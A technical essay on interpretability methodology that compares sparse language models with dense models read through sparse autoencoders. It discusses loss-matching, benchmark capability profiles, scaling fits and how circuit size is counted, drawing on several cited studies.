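The 16-fold figure is an average over tasks. If it is a geometric mean, the circuits could be 16 times smaller on every task, or 256 times smaller on ten tasks and no smaller on the other ten. A reader who cares about one kind of behaviour, such as tracking a variable's type, needs the ratio for that task.

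The dense model's circuits in this comparison consist of its own neurons, attention channels and connections to the residual stream, not SAE features. Gao and colleagues matched the two models on intact loss. The experiment shows that weight-sparse training makes the model's own units much easier to isolate, but it doesn't show whether the sparse model would have smaller circuits than a dense model read through SAE features.

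### Why one pair can mislead

Several sparse models can match a dense model's loss but differ in circuit size, because wider networks with fewer nonzero weights tend to have smaller circuits. Each would be a valid match but would give a different ratio, so fixing the loss doesn't determine which sparse model to use.

A better comparison uses the capability-interpretability frontier of each family. For circuit size, we can write it as

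$$c^*(L)=\min\{\,c(m): L(m)\le L\,\},$$

where $m$ runs over the models in a family, $L(m)$ is a model's pretraining loss and $c(m)$ its average circuit size. The experimenter computes $c^*$ separately for sparse and dense models and compares the two curves at every loss that both families reach.

Gao and colleagues plotted such a frontier for sparse models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Their pretraining losses ranged from about 0.9 to 1.3 nats, and their circuits had roughly 500 to 4,000 connections. Circuit size varied only about 8-fold across these models, so a slight mismatch in loss is unlikely to explain a 16-fold difference between the sparse and dense models. But the 16-fold result comes from one model of each kind, so it doesn't show whether the ratio grows or shrinks as the models improve, which matters most to anyone hoping to use the method on larger models.

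Researchers need to search for the dense frontier as thoroughly as the sparse one, because dense models can also vary in width, depth and training length. Some combinations will have smaller circuits than others at the same loss. If researchers try many sparse designs but only one dense design, they will tend to overstate the advantage of sparsity.

### Thirty-five Sparse Transformers

Korznikov and colleagues trained a whole grid of models. Each has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and trained on 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. The MLP in each layer computes

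$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\mathrm{in}}x)\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK works as it does in a TopK autoencoder, but here it is part of the language model from the start of training. The weights themselves are dense.

The grid has 35 models, one for each combination of width and number of active neurons. Each MLP has $256M$ neurons, where the width multiplier $M$ is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. The number of active neurons $K$ is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, and the unlimited models are dense.

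Loss fell steadily as the models became wider and as more neurons were allowed to be active. The two effects were almost perfectly multiplicative, meaning that a change in $K$ altered the loss by nearly the same proportion at every width. Korznikov and colleagues therefore fitted

$$L(M,K)=1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015},$$

which accounts for 94.4% of the variation in loss. The exponents show how much width makes up for sparsity. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and widening the MLPs about 2.3-fold brings it back down.

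Dead neurons limit how far this can go in practice. At $M=64$ and $K=8$, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, even though training regularly reinitialised neurons that had stopped responding. Korznikov and colleagues chose $M=32$ and $K=8$ for their main model, in which 3.5% of the neurons were dead. This model has 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active on each token, and a loss of 1.466 nats.

The dense model with the same loss has $M=4$, or 1,024 neurons per layer. The main model's MLPs are thus eight times as wide, and it has about 5.7 times as many weights outside the embeddings. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the main model took very roughly 5.7 times as much compute to train with ordinary dense multiplication. This is far below the 100- to 1,000-fold estimate for weight-sparse models, but the Sparse Transformer, unlike those models, keeps every connection.

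To score interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from the text that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. The neuron was active in half of these examples, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
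|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, $M=1$ | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, $M=4$ (same loss as the sparse model) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, $M=32$ (same width as the sparse model) | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $M=32$, $K=8$ | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the sparse model's score as 43% higher than the loss-matched dense model's. Its margin above chance is about 3.5 times as large. The difference is far too large on either scale to come from the choice of neurons. However, all 35 models share one random seed and one order of training data, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

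### What the width-matched model adds

In the loss-matched pair, the sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the dense one, so its neurons might be easier to describe because each does a narrower job, not because few are active at once. The dense model with $M=32$ tests this because it has as many neurons as the sparse model but no limit on how many are active.

Width seems to help. The score rises from 0.605 for the loss-matched dense model to 0.667 for the width-matched one, although the intervals overlap. Limiting the wide model to eight active neurons raises the score to 0.866. Width therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total gap, and sparsity for the rest.

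The width-matched dense model isn't matched on loss. With $K$ set to its full number of neurons, the fitted law predicts a loss near 1.30 nats, well below the sparse model's 1.466. On its own, this control would not rule out that the sparse model looks more interpretable because it is less capable. The dense models give some evidence against that explanation, because their interpretability scores rise with width, and so with capability.

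The split between width and sparsity could also depend on which is changed first. Korznikov and colleagues widened the dense model first and then looked at the effect of sparsity. A narrow sparse model, with $M=4$ and $K=8$, would show how much sparsity helps without the extra width. The released grid includes this model, so testing it requires no new training. The law also predicts that its loss nearly equals that of the narrowest dense model, about 1.56 nats. Scoring it would therefore give a second loss-matched pair at a lower capability, and a first indication of whether the advantage changes along the frontier.

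Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared a weight-sparse model trained on simple stories with a dense model that they describe as having the same architecture. They tested whether a short description could predict where removing a single weight would change a model's predictions. The description held up reliably on new text for 9.6% of nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense model. The dense model is presumably more capable because it has no sparsity constraint, so with only architecture matched, the gap may reflect capability as well as sparsity. A second dense model with the sparse model's loss would help separate the two.

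### Different routes to the same loss

How a model reaches a given loss can affect its interpretability. Suppose a weight-sparse model's loss is 0.05 nats higher than a dense model's. Given the trends Gao and colleagues found, closing the gap by training on more tokens would tend to enlarge the circuits, while widening the network would tend to shrink them. Either change would match the two models on loss, so a reported ratio needs to come with the training length, the width and the number of nonzero weights.

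How the dense model reaches the matched loss also matters. Korznikov and colleagues matched the sparse model with a smaller dense model trained on the same number of tokens. Mack and colleagues kept the dense model's size and stopped training after 3.0 billion tokens, although the sparse model had trained on 20 billion. If circuits in dense models also grow during training, stopping early would make the dense model look more interpretable than full training would. But an early-stopped model may have fewer well-developed features for an SAE to find. Testing both a smaller dense model and an early-stopped one would show whether the result depends on this choice.

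The learning-rate schedule also matters, because training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the loss fall faster. Mack and colleagues' 3-billion-token dense run had lowered its learning rate by the time it reached a loss of 2.828 nats, close to the sparse model's 2.808. (Both figures come from the noisier measurements made during training.) The longer dense run was still at its highest learning rate when it passed the sparse model's loss, after 5.42 billion tokens.

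This changes how much extra training sparsity appears to require. The sparse model needed 6.7 times as many tokens as the shorter dense run but only 3.7 times as many as the longer one. Mack and colleagues combine the higher ratio with the extra time per token to estimate that a ParityTransformer of this size takes 8 to 14 times as much computing time to train as a dense model of similar capability. With the lower ratio, the bottom of that range would fall to about 4.5. The shorter run is the fairer comparison because both it and the sparse model had finished lowering their learning rates. It is also the fairer comparison for interpretability, since a checkpoint from the middle of a run may be organised differently from a finished model with the same loss.

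### Matching the spliced loss

Like Gao and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues had no SAE in their dense model and matched the sparse model to the dense model's intact loss. A comparison with an SAE's reconstruction of the dense model would instead match the sparse model to the dense model's loss with the SAE spliced in, which is higher.

The law for the Sparse Transformers allows a rough calculation of how much this would change. Suppose that splicing raises the loss of the dense model with $M=4$ by 2%, from 1.466 to 1.495 nats. A sparse partner with eight active neurons could then also have a loss 2% higher, and its width $M'$ would satisfy

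$$\Big(\frac{M'}{32}\Big)^{-0.038}=1.02,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M'=32\times1.02^{-1/0.038}\approx19.$$

The sparse model could be about 1.7 times narrower, or it could keep its width and have about two active neurons instead of eight, although the grid has no model with fewer than eight to check this. A narrower model might score lower, as the narrower dense models did, while a sparser one might score higher. Matching on the spliced loss therefore doesn't necessarily favour the sparse side.

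The law isn't accurate enough to choose the partner. For the main model it predicts a loss of 1.441 nats, 0.025 below the measured 1.466. This error is nearly as large as the assumed splicing penalty of 0.029 nats and equivalent to changing the width by a factor of about 1.6. The confidence interval for the width exponent gives a misleadingly narrow range for $M'$, from 18 to 20, because it leaves out how far individual models lie from the fitted curve.

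It is safer to use models whose loss has been measured, and most of them already exist. According to the law, the sparse models with $M=16$ and $M=32$ differ in loss by about 2.7%, so they probably lie on either side of a 2% penalty. An experimenter could train SAEs for the dense model, measure its loss with the SAEs spliced in, and interpolate between the two sparse models' scores at that loss.

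The assumed 2% is also probably too low for a full comparison. It is a little more than the loss increase from splicing one SAE into an MLP output in Gemma 2 2B, whereas all five of the Sparse Transformer's MLPs are sparse. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced every MLP in their four-layer transformer with transcoders, the loss rose by at least 12%. With a penalty of that size, the law gives a sparse partner with $M$ near 1.7, less than half the width of the dense model. The 0.866 score comes from a model with about 19 times as many neurons as this partner, so we could learn little from it about such a small model.

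### A loss-matched dense model with SAEs

Mack and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison, because they trained SAEs on their dense baselines. They compared the SAE features with the ParityTransformer's own features on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, with mixed results.

One test measures how well a few features can identify a known concept. The ParityTransformer scored 0.802, compared with 0.786 for a TopK SAE and 0.769 for a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The ParityTransformer also showed almost no *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases where it applies because a more specific feature activates instead. In separate experiments on three known circuits, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to ParityTransformer features than to SAE features.

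On automated interpretability, however, the ParityTransformer scored 0.796, below the TopK SAE's 0.859 and the Matryoshka SAE's 0.891. On the same kind of test, Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model had scored much higher than the raw neurons of its dense partner. The two experiments differ in architecture, size and data, so the reversal could have several causes. One possibility is that SAE features are much easier to describe than raw neurons. If so, a comparison with raw neurons is weak evidence of how a sparse model would compare with a dense model with an SAE.

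Mack and colleagues also matched on the dense model's intact loss, measured without SAEs. Their sparse model has a bottleneck in front of each of its 24 MLPs, so a dense model explained to the same extent would need an SAE at each of those places. If splicing in all of these SAEs added even 0.1 nats, the dense model's loss would rise from 2.828 to about 2.93, and the two models would no longer match on loss.

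The longer dense run could be a better match. According to *vanilla-large-20B*, its loss after 20 billion tokens is 0.254 nats below the sparse model's after the same number of tokens. An experimenter could train SAEs on several checkpoints from this run and choose the checkpoint whose *spliced* loss equals the sparse model's 2.796 nats. This would work as long as the SAEs added no more than 0.254 nats to the loss. Replacing just four MLPs in Bushnaq and colleagues' small transformer added more than that. With SAEs in front of all 24 MLPs, even the fully trained dense model might therefore have a higher loss than the ParityTransformer.

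## Does equal loss mean equal capability?

Matching on pretraining loss assumes that two models with the same average loss can do the same things. This is close to true among dense models trained on the same data, but the assumption can fail badly between a dense model and a natively sparse one. The clearest example comes from a results table that was originally interpreted as showing the opposite.

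### A matched pair with very different scores

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained ordinary transformers and activation-sparse versions of them on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. In the sparse versions, every layer except the last two keeps the 64 largest entries of its output vector and sets the rest to zero. A reader can treat the surviving entries much like the features of a TopK autoencoder, with no reconstruction to splice in. The weights stay dense. Training converged better when the limit came in gradually, over the first 20% of the run:

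$$y=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,m\odot f(x).$$

Here $f$ is an activation function such as ReLU, $m$ is 1 for the 64 largest entries and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.

Takahashi and colleagues compare models of equal width, where the sparse model always has the higher loss. But some dense and sparse models of different widths in their table have almost the same loss. A dense model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 has a validation perplexity of 11.76, or 2.465 nats. TopK models of twice the width reach 11.77 with 16 layers and 11.63 with 24, both within about 0.01 nats of the dense model.

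| Measure | Chance | Dense, 24 layers | TopK, 16 layers | TopK, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | – | 11.76 | 11.77 | 11.63 |
| WikiText perplexity | – | 15.99 | 20.34 | 21.98 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | – | 49.29 | 35.48 | 31.91 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | about 0% | 31.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 56.3% | 35.5% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 32.1% | 27.7% | 27.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 24.1% | 20.8% | 21.4% |
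| OpenBookQA | 25% | 21.8% | 27.2% | 27.8% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 48.9% | 52.1% | 52.3% |

The largest gap is on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The dense model answers more than half correctly, while the two TopK models are not far above guessing. The TopK models are also close to chance on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. On LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage from a novel, the deeper TopK model does better than the dense one.

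The models' losses don't even match on other text. On WikiText, the 24-layer TopK model's perplexity is 37% higher than the dense model's, but on LAMBADA it is 35% lower. Measuring loss on two more corpora takes little work, and here it would have shown the mismatch without any benchmark.

Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracies as "largely on par with the baseline" and say that scores for the two 24-layer models of width 2,048 differ by just a few points. But their table gives 64.1% for the dense model and 32.6% for the TopK model on ARC-Easy. Their description looks more plausible for the other benchmarks, partly because both models are near chance on three of them. The average of all six accuracies differs by only 2.9 points between the dense model and the 24-layer TopK model in the table above, which hides a 24-point gap on ARC-Easy.

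Some of the reported accuracies may be copying errors. In the paper's appendix, a TopK model with 128 active units has exactly the same six accuracies as the dense baseline, although their perplexities differ. Other rows repeat in the same way. A replication should therefore start by scoring the models again.

### What the later version changes

A Japanese version of the paper by Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) has a different table, which compares dense models of width 1,024 with TopK models of width 3,072. It omits the width-2,048 TopK models, so it can't be used to confirm or correct the matched pair. The column labeled perplexity contains logarithms of perplexity. The dense models' values match the 2025 figures to three decimals, which suggests that the researchers scored the same dense models again.

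At 24 layers, the wider TopK model has a lower loss than the dense model (2.246 nats against 2.465) but scores lower on ARC-Easy (47.1% against 57.4%). According to the Japanese version, the dense models stay ahead on that benchmark at every depth. On HellaSwag the two models are nearly level, at 36.7% and 37.4%, and their six-benchmark averages are 36.4% and 37.7%. If loss determined capability, the sparse model's 0.22-nat advantage should have put it clearly ahead on most of these tests.

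The scoring method must have changed between versions, because the same dense model's score rose from 21.8% to 31.6% on OpenBookQA and fell from 31.6% to 21.4% on LAMBADA. One possibility is that one version ranked answers by total probability, which favours short answers, and the other adjusted for length. This makes scores from the two tables hard to combine, although ARC-Easy scores changed by no more than 2.5 points for any dense model.

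### When loss predicts scores

The 2025 table also shows how well loss predicts scores within one family. It has six dense models, with two widths and three depths, and losses from 2.23 to 2.69 nats. A straight line fitted to their ARC-Easy scores gives

$$\text{score}\approx 57.5-29.4\,(L-2.44),$$

in percentage points, where $L$ is the loss in nats. Every dense model lies within one point of the line. Similar lines fit HellaSwag and LAMBADA accuracy equally well. Width and depth hardly matter once the loss is known. An 8-layer dense model of width 2,048, with a loss of 2.42 nats, scores 58.1% on ARC-Easy, about what a deeper and narrower model with that loss should score.

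The same line predicts 57.1% for the 24-layer TopK model of width 2,048, which scored 32.6%. It predicts about 63% for the wider model in the Japanese version, which scored 47.1%. The predictions for these sparse models are 16 to 25 points too high, whereas those for dense models were accurate to within a point.

This can happen because loss is an average over many kinds of token. If tokens of kind $g$ make up a fraction $w_g$ of the text, and the model's average loss on them is $L_g$, then

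$$L=\sum_g w_g L_g .$$

A benchmark usually depends on only a few of these kinds of token. When dense models trained on the same data get larger, their losses on the different kinds tend to fall together regularly, so the average loss is a good guide to the loss on each kind. A different architecture can learn some kinds relatively better and others relatively worse. If its average loss equals a dense model's, these differences cancel in the average but can still affect the benchmark score.

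Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of tokens complete a rare fact, and that a sparse model is 2 nats worse than its dense partner on those tokens and 0.02 nats better on all the others. The two models have almost the same average loss, but the sparse model gives the right fact only about a seventh of the probability that the dense model does. A benchmark of rare facts would show a large gap, while most other tests would show none.

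Nobody has established whether this explains the ARC-Easy result. ARC-Easy's school science questions depend on recalled facts, while LAMBADA passages often contain the missing word or strong clues to it, so the TopK models may be better at using context and worse at recall. Another possible explanation, suggested by their high WikiText perplexity, is that they do worse on text unlike their training data. But LAMBADA is also unlike the educational web pages they were trained on, and they do well on it. Comparing losses on the correct ARC answers, with and without a passage that contains the relevant fact, would help separate the two explanations.

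### Do sparse and dense models find the same tokens hard?

Gao and colleagues went beyond average loss and compared the losses of weight-sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The correlation was strong, about the same as between two dense models trained with different random seeds. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model behave similarly.

One of their circuit studies supports the same view. A weight-sparse model tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging the activity of an "open bracket" detector over the context. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability. A shared failure of this kind is more informative than a shared score, although this is only one behaviour.

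The token correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the variation in loss comes from the text, as it does for whole passages. In the rare-fact example, suppose the difficulty shared by both models has a standard deviation of 2 nats across tokens, and each model adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The two models' losses would then correlate at 0.941 without the handicap on rare facts and at 0.937 with it. A comparison with different seeds would be unlikely to reveal so small a difference.

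The two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues trained models with sparse weights on Python code, which contains few of the facts that ARC-Easy tests, whereas Takahashi and colleagues made only the activations sparse. Breaking the loss difference down by kind of token would be more useful than using one correlation for both. For code, the groups might include brackets, indentation, names already in the file and names from outside libraries.

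### Benchmark scores after splicing

A dense model with an SAE spliced in may also match a sparse model's loss even though splicing has damaged some of its abilities more than others. Researchers have published far fewer benchmark scores for spliced models than measurements of how much splicing raises loss.

*Line of Sight* (2025) studied models that read both images and text. The researchers replaced activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions and measured the loss recovered relative to zero ablation. The scores were fairly competitive with those for text-only models. On questions about images, accuracy fell slightly when they used reconstructions only at image-token positions. When they used them at every position, accuracy fell to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. Part of the discrepancy between loss recovered and accuracy probably arises because the zero-ablation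 baseline makes the loss-recovered scores look high. The two were also measured on different data, so the SAE may have reconstructed the question prompts especially badly.

Chen and colleagues spliced SAEs into models and tested them on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), HellaSwag, and TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions). Low-rank adaptation improved the models' overall performance on these benchmarks, so splicing in the SAEs had presumably lowered it. A comparison with a natively sparse model would need separate capability profiles for the adapted and unadapted models.

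*Continual LLM Upcycling* (2026) gives more detailed figures for a related kind of damage. It makes a dense model activation-sparse for efficiency, using extra training in which a small predictor chooses which MLP neurons run. It compares this with a cruder method that cuts activations fourfold after training by keeping only the largest. The cruder method resembles running a dense model on its most active neurons without the linear correction described earlier.

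A raw drop of a few points means different things on different tests, so the table also gives the share of the above-chance score that survives:

$$r=\frac{\text{sparse score}-\text{chance}}{\text{dense score}-\text{chance}}.$$

| Benchmark | Chance | Dense | Cut after training | Trained to be sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 77.0 | 75.4 (97% kept) | 77.1 (100% kept) |
| MMLU-Pro | about 10% | 50.0 | 42.4 (81% kept) | 48.8 (97% kept) |
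| LiveCodeBench | about 0% | 34.4 | 23.9 (69% kept) | 26.9 (78% kept) |

The drop in scores varies by benchmark. MMLU scores hardly change under either method. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version that requires more reasoning, the crude cut removes a fifth of the above-chance score. Both methods reduce scores most on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. The trained sparse model matches or slightly exceeds the dense one on MBPP and MultiPL-E, which require shorter programs, so code in general doesn't seem to be the problem. Scores may drop more on problems with long solutions because a small error has more chances to spoil the answer.

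These models contain no SAE, and their activations are much less sparse than an SAE's features. Their results support the suspicion that splicing harms multi-step work first, but don't measure that harm. The evidence on rare knowledge is weaker still, because MMLU mostly tests material that appears often in training data. A model could keep its MMLU score while losing obscure names and dates.

Long contexts are also largely untested. Takahashi and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, evaluated with a context of 256, and list long-context performance as an open question.

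For chat, the SAE's training text may matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on chat data captured a feature for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on general text did not. Splicing in an SAE trained on general text could therefore weaken refusals with little effect on loss over web text. A study by He and colleagues, however, found a usable refusal feature in SAEs trained on educational web pages. Amplifying it raised Qwen3-4B's refusals of unsafe prompts in one test from 68.5% to 95%. This shows that the SAE has a direction that can cause refusals, but testing whether the model still refuses normally when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction would require measuring refusals with the SAE spliced in and no feature amplified.

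### How much performance should an explanation preserve?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an explanation of a model must preserve nearly all of the model's performance to account for its most advanced abilities. In an online exchange, he estimated that an explanation preserving less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, relative to a baseline that predicts from single tokens or pairs of tokens, would perform only at the level of GPT-3.5. Such an explanation may cover only what the weaker model could already do.

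Another participant replied that performance on all web text doesn't matter if the explanation is meant for a narrow task. Greenblatt agreed and gave an example in which GPT-3.5 solves half as many programming problems as GPT-4. An explanation that preserves 80% of GPT-4's accuracy would then outperform GPT-3.5, so it must capture something GPT-3.5 lacks. But Greenblatt expected 80% of task accuracy to be much harder to preserve than 80% of the loss on web text, because accuracy is more sensitive to damage. The LiveCodeBench result fits that expectation, since a model that matches its dense original on MMLU keeps only 78% of the original's score on LiveCodeBench.

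The participant also suggested that a new model's dangerous abilities might appear so abruptly that even a badly degraded version would have some that the previous model lacked. Greenblatt was sceptical that this would make much difference.

Greenblatt's example needs the weaker model because a percentage means little without it. Among the six dense models in the 2025 table, the weakest gets 64% of the strongest model's above-chance score on ARC-Easy but only 30% on HellaSwag. A spliced model that kept 60% of the strongest model's above-chance score on each test would therefore do no better than the weakest dense model on ARC-Easy but far better on HellaSwag.

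Training compute gives a more consistent scale. For each task, an experimenter can find how much pretraining an ordinary model needs to match the spliced model's score. The compute-equivalent ratio makes the same comparison for loss. Greenblatt thought explaining a large share of training compute might be easier on some tasks than on web text, such as those where people perform as well as the model. However, a single task supplies less data than web text, so the estimate is noisier.

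### Matching on a profile of tasks

A profile replaces the single loss with several scores, each from a task that can distinguish models of the relevant size. A task can do this if scores rise steadily as models in the dense family improve, and the total rise is many times the statistical error. In the 2025 table, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and LAMBADA meet both conditions.

The experimenter can then convert each of the sparse model's scores into the loss at which a dense model gets the same score. For the 24-layer TopK model of width 2,048, whose measured loss is 2.45 nats, the fitted lines give very different answers:

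- On LAMBADA accuracy, it performs like a dense model with a loss of about 2.34 nats.
- On HellaSwag, it performs like one with a loss of about 2.70 nats, just beyond the weakest dense model tested.
- On ARC-Easy, it falls far below the whole dense family. The weakest dense model, at 2.69 nats, still scores 50.0%.

No single dense model matches this profile, and one chosen by averaging the three figures would be too strong on some tasks and too weak on others. It is better to match models separately for each task, which suits circuit studies because a circuit is also specific to one task. The dense circuit for a science question would come from a model that answers such questions as well as the sparse model does, and the one for a LAMBADA passage would come from a different dense model.

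Some interpretability scores describe the whole model, so the dense model used for comparison cannot change from task to task. The experimenter can then bracket the sparse model with two dense models, one at least as good on every task and one no better on any, much as one would use the checkpoints on either side of a target loss.

Such a check would help with one of the few comparisons that include an SAE. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose experts each write to their own coordinate of the MLP layer's output. It reached a loss of 2.417 nats, and a dense model with nearly the same computation per token reached 2.452. They scored readability by how much better a description fits its own coordinate than other coordinates. The sparse model scored 0.523, the dense model's coordinates 0.375, and an SAE on the dense model 0.489. They call the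 sparse model comparable to the dense SAE. But the sparse model has 274 million weights to the dense model's 104 million, and the near match in loss can't rule out that the extra weights help it recall facts without helping it reason.

For a dense model with SAEs, the profile should use scores measured with SAE reconstructions spliced into the model at every token position the explanation is supposed to cover. *Line of Sight* shows how much the choice of positions can matter. For tasks that require long answers, the SAEs also have to stay in place while the model generates them.

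Today's weight-sparse models are too small for most standard benchmarks, but simpler tasks can still give a profile of their capabilities. The 20 Python tasks of Gao and colleagues include closing brackets, copying variable names, swapping two variables and choosing whether to open a file for reading or writing. Each task has two possible continuations, and a guesser that gives them equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats. Pruning brings the circuits from different models to the same loss as each other, but the full models may still differ, and reporting each full model's loss on all 20 tasks before pruning would show where. Loss on the right answer is more sensitive than accuracy because it can improve before the model's choice changes.

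Scores near chance should not count towards a match. The usual WinoGrande test has 1,267 questions about what an ambiguous word refers to, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 12 models in the 2025 table range in perplexity from 9.33 to 16.13, yet all score between 48.9% and 53.2%. Matching on WinoGrande could pair a dense model of perplexity 11.22, which scores 51.1%, with a TopK model of perplexity 16.13, which scores 50.1%. Their losses differ by 0.36 nats, so the match would do nothing to remove the capability confound.

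## Is the interpretability measure fair to both sides?

Once two models have the same capability, the experimenter still has to score how understandable each one is. Researchers have done this in three ways: by the size of the circuit that remains after pruning, by the accuracy of the descriptions a language model writes for single units, and by the share of individual weights that a short rule explains. All three scores count or sample units, and a natively sparse model has different units from a dense model with an SAE.

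### What counts as a unit

Gao and colleagues count nodes and edges in a weight-sparse transformer. A *node* is an MLP neuron, an attention channel, or a coordinate of the residual stream at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to one coordinate makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. The only other parts of the model are normalisation and the table of token pairs.

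In a dense model with SAEs, the features can serve as nodes, but they have no obvious edges. Between the features of one layer and those of the next lie a dense attention module and a dense MLP, so the effect of one feature on another changes with the prompt. Transcoders come closer to having fixed edges. If feature $i$ writes along direction $d_i$ and a later feature $j$ reads along direction $e_j$, the direct connection between them is

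$$V_{ji}=e_j^\top d_i .$$

This number is almost never zero. Two unrelated unit vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a dot product of about 0.02, and two layers with 16,384 features each have 268 million such pairs. Most of these small connections probably reflect crowding, not computation. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls weights the most natural global components of a network, since each describes the same direct effect in every context, but says superposition makes them hard to read. Gao and colleagues describe a related problem with cross-layer transcoders, where the connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit.

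Even the number of nodes depends on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) traces circuits in Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of unit. The model has 234 components (attention heads and whole MLPs), 239,616 MLP neurons, and 425,984 SAE features with a dictionary of about 16,000 at each of its 26 layers. A circuit with 1% of the units would contain about two components, 2,400 neurons or 4,300 features. Experimenters should therefore report absolute counts, though the units being counted still differ greatly in complexity.

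The node count also needs to account for the SAE's reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes the error on the original prompt and holds it fixed, much as a local replacement model does. Arora and colleagues let the error enter the circuit as a node if it matters enough. That adds one to the node count, although the error at a single token of their model, Llama 3.1 8B, is a vector of 4,096 unexplained numbers. A fair comparison requires leaving the error out, which would probably make the SAE circuits larger because more features would be needed to make up for it.

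### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues find a circuit by learning a mask over the nodes. Each node $i$ has a parameter $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1 and stays in the circuit only if $\tau_i$ is positive:

$$\tilde x_i=m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\mu_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\tau_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\mu_i$ is its average over the pretraining text. Under this mean ablation, a removed node still contributes a constant, but it no longer carries information about the prompt. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise

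$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i m_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of each node. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the training procedure substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it computes gradients. Afterwards a search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit's task loss is exactly 0.15 nats. Because pruned models are often badly calibrated, the procedure also fits a scale and a shift to the final output scores. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether that last step is principled.

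Learned masks find much smaller circuits than the usual method, which ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect and keeps the top ones. Researchers have mostly used such rankings to build circuits from SAE features. According to Gao and colleagues, one well-known method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. Those circuits come from other models and tasks, so they can't replace the missing comparison. Some of their size may also be due to the search method, so a fair test would use the same method on both sides.

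The mask minimises nodes, but the headline score counts edges, and this choice matters more for dense models. Suppose an MLP circuit contains $n$ neurons, reads from $r$ coordinates and writes to $w$. In a dense model it has

$$n(r+w)$$

edges, because every neuron connects to every coordinate. With 10 neurons, 20 reads and 20 writes, that is 400 edges. A sparse model's circuit could have the same 50 nodes but only four connections per neuron, or 40 edges. The edge count would then be ten times smaller without any difference in nodes. This is a real advantage for someone tracing connections by hand. But the 16-fold difference between loss-matched models is a difference in edges, and it doesn't show that the sparse model uses 16 times fewer parts.

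Edge counts can also make a sparse circuit look simpler than it is. Gao and colleagues' diagram of the bracket-counting circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 edges. The channels in it have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the diagram leaves out another 59 units with 1,217 edges. Most of these do nothing for the task, but a reader without task data would have to examine them to learn that. The circuit for closing quotation marks is much cleaner and uses 9 of its components' 41 edges. Gao and colleagues chose these circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

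How an experimenter removes nodes also affects the count. Many SAE studies use pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a singular or plural subject. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only features whose activation differs between the two prompts can receive a score, which leaves roughly 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example out of 425,984. Gao and colleagues also tried a paired method and found it much easier to get good scores, but the circuits were incomplete. In one task, each pair of prompts used the same variable name, so the method ignored the part of the model that copies the name. A paired SAE circuit could look smaller than a mean-ablated sparse circuit for this reason alone.

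### Does the pruned circuit show what the model does?

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. Removing only the circuit badly damaged task performance. This check would expose a circuit the model doesn't use, but not one the model uses in a different way.

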